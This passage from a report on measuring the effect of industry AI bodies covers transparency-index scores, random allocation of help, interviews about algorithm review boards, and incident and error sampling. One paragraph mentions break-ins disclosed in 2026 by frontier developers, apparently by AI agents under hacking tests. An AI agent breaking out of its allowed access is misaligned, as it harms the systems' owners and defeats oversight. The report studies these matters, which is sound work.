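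The transparency index shows how noisy real scores can be. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, the month the second index came out, so their score changes over the following year can be compared with those of non-members. Amazon lost two points and Meta lost 29. Among non-members, Mistral lost 37 points, Writer gained 16 and IBM gained 31. With only two joiners and such large swings, any estimate of membership's effect would be meaningless.

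The longer record is no better. The five members in the index averaged 38.0 in October 2023, three months after the Forum began, and 38.4 in 2025. Nearly all the indicators changed in between, so the similar averages don't show that the members made no progress. Individual scores also moved far more than the average, with Amazon rising by 27 points and Meta falling by 23.

A body can avoid many of these difficulties by drawing lots to decide which members it helps first. Suppose 126 members want help to put new guidance into practice, but the staff can help only 63 this year. If the 63 are chosen by lot, the two groups should be similar at the start, and a difference a year later is probably due to the help. This tests the effect of the help rather than of membership, but that is usually more useful to know when a body is deciding how to spend its money. Members are also less likely to object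 to waiting if chance decides the order.

### Asking the businesses that use AI

Rating organisations by their public documents works badly for most members of a cross-sector body. A regional bank or a clinic may use AI every day and publish nothing about it, so evaluators have to ask its staff.

Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who work with AI or data, including four in health and three in finance, about how organisations govern AI internally. The interviews give some idea of what a sector committee would find if it asked its own members for results, but they are not evidence about industry bodies.

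Eight of the 17 worked with a committee that reviews algorithms, including everyone in health and both people from finance companies. Four of those eight committees had no settled measure of success. The other four used very different ones:

- One health committee counted its approvals and the problems it had caught before a tool went into use.
- Another health committee counted the tools it had registered and reviewed, and recorded the outcomes of its reviews.
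- One finance committee counted problems that staff had failed to fix by the deadline.
- The other finance committee considered itself successful if there were no public failures.

The number of overdue repairs is probably the most useful of these, because it shows whether anyone acts on the committee's findings. The number of problems caught is hard to interpret, because it can rise when reviewers become more careful or when developers become more careless. A lack of public failures is weak evidence when failures are rare or easy to hide. To compare its members, a body would first have to get them to count the same things.

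The finance interviews also show how easily a body could take credit for a regulator's work. Both finance committees reviewed every model, with more scrutiny for riskier ones. But banks had strict controls on their models long before most AI bodies existed, largely because supervisors expected them. If a banking committee surveyed its members and found that they all review their models, it would learn almost nothing about its own influence.

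The survey should therefore cover when each practice began and what prompted it. Respondents should also name one decision from the past year that the body's guidance changed, and provide a dated document that records it. The best respondent is someone other than the company's representative on the committee, because the representative has spent many hours there and will want to believe they were worthwhile. Learning that a purchasing manager has never heard of the guidance is more informative than hearing the representative praise it.

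Results can also be skewed by who chooses to answer. Hadley and colleagues contacted 35 people, some of them through professional conferences and social media, and about half agreed to an interview. People who go to a conference on fairness in computing are probably more interested in responsible AI than their colleagues. A body that sends a questionnaire to all its members will have the same problem, because companies that ignored its guidance are likely to ignore the questionnaire too. It would do better to choose 40 members at random and telephone them until most have answered.

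The interviews took place between July and September 2023, when many businesses were only beginning to use generative AI. Three of the 17 interviewees discussed using it in their work. The same questions would probably get quite different answers now.

### Counting harms

Economists could test whether Responsible Care reduced pollution because American law made chemical plants report their toxic releases whether or not they belonged to the programme. AI has no comparable record. Much of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from the companies involved, and a careful company may find and disclose more incidents than a careless one.

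The break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer of 2026 show why it is hard to judge a body's effect on its members. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum clearly did not prevent them. But the members also build many of the most capable agents and test them for hacking, so they have more opportunities for this kind of accident. To judge whether the Forum reduces the risk, one would need to know how many such tests members and non-members ran, and how many incidents each group failed to notice or report.

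Reported incidents can rise because a body has succeeded. Suppose its members have 20 serious incidents in a year and report six of them (30%). The body then persuades them to be more careful and more open, and the next year they have 12 incidents and report nine (75%). Incidents have fallen by 40% but reports have risen by 50%, so a journalist who had only the reports would conclude that the body had failed.

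A better measure of harm doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report it. In the hospital example, independent doctors could read a random sample of AI-drafted summaries as patients received them, without knowing which hospital each came from, and count the serious mistakes, once before the recommendation and again a year later.

The sample has to be large. If the share of summaries with a serious mistake fell from 5% to 3%, samples of 400 summaries before and 400 after would contain about 20 and 12 such mistakes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 in each sample, the figures would be about 100 and 60, which would be very unlikely to be due to chance. At five minutes per summary, reading all 4,000 would take about 330 hours, and adding a comparison group of hospitals outside the body would double that. Split among 24 hospitals, the work would take about 28 hours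 of a doctor's time at each.
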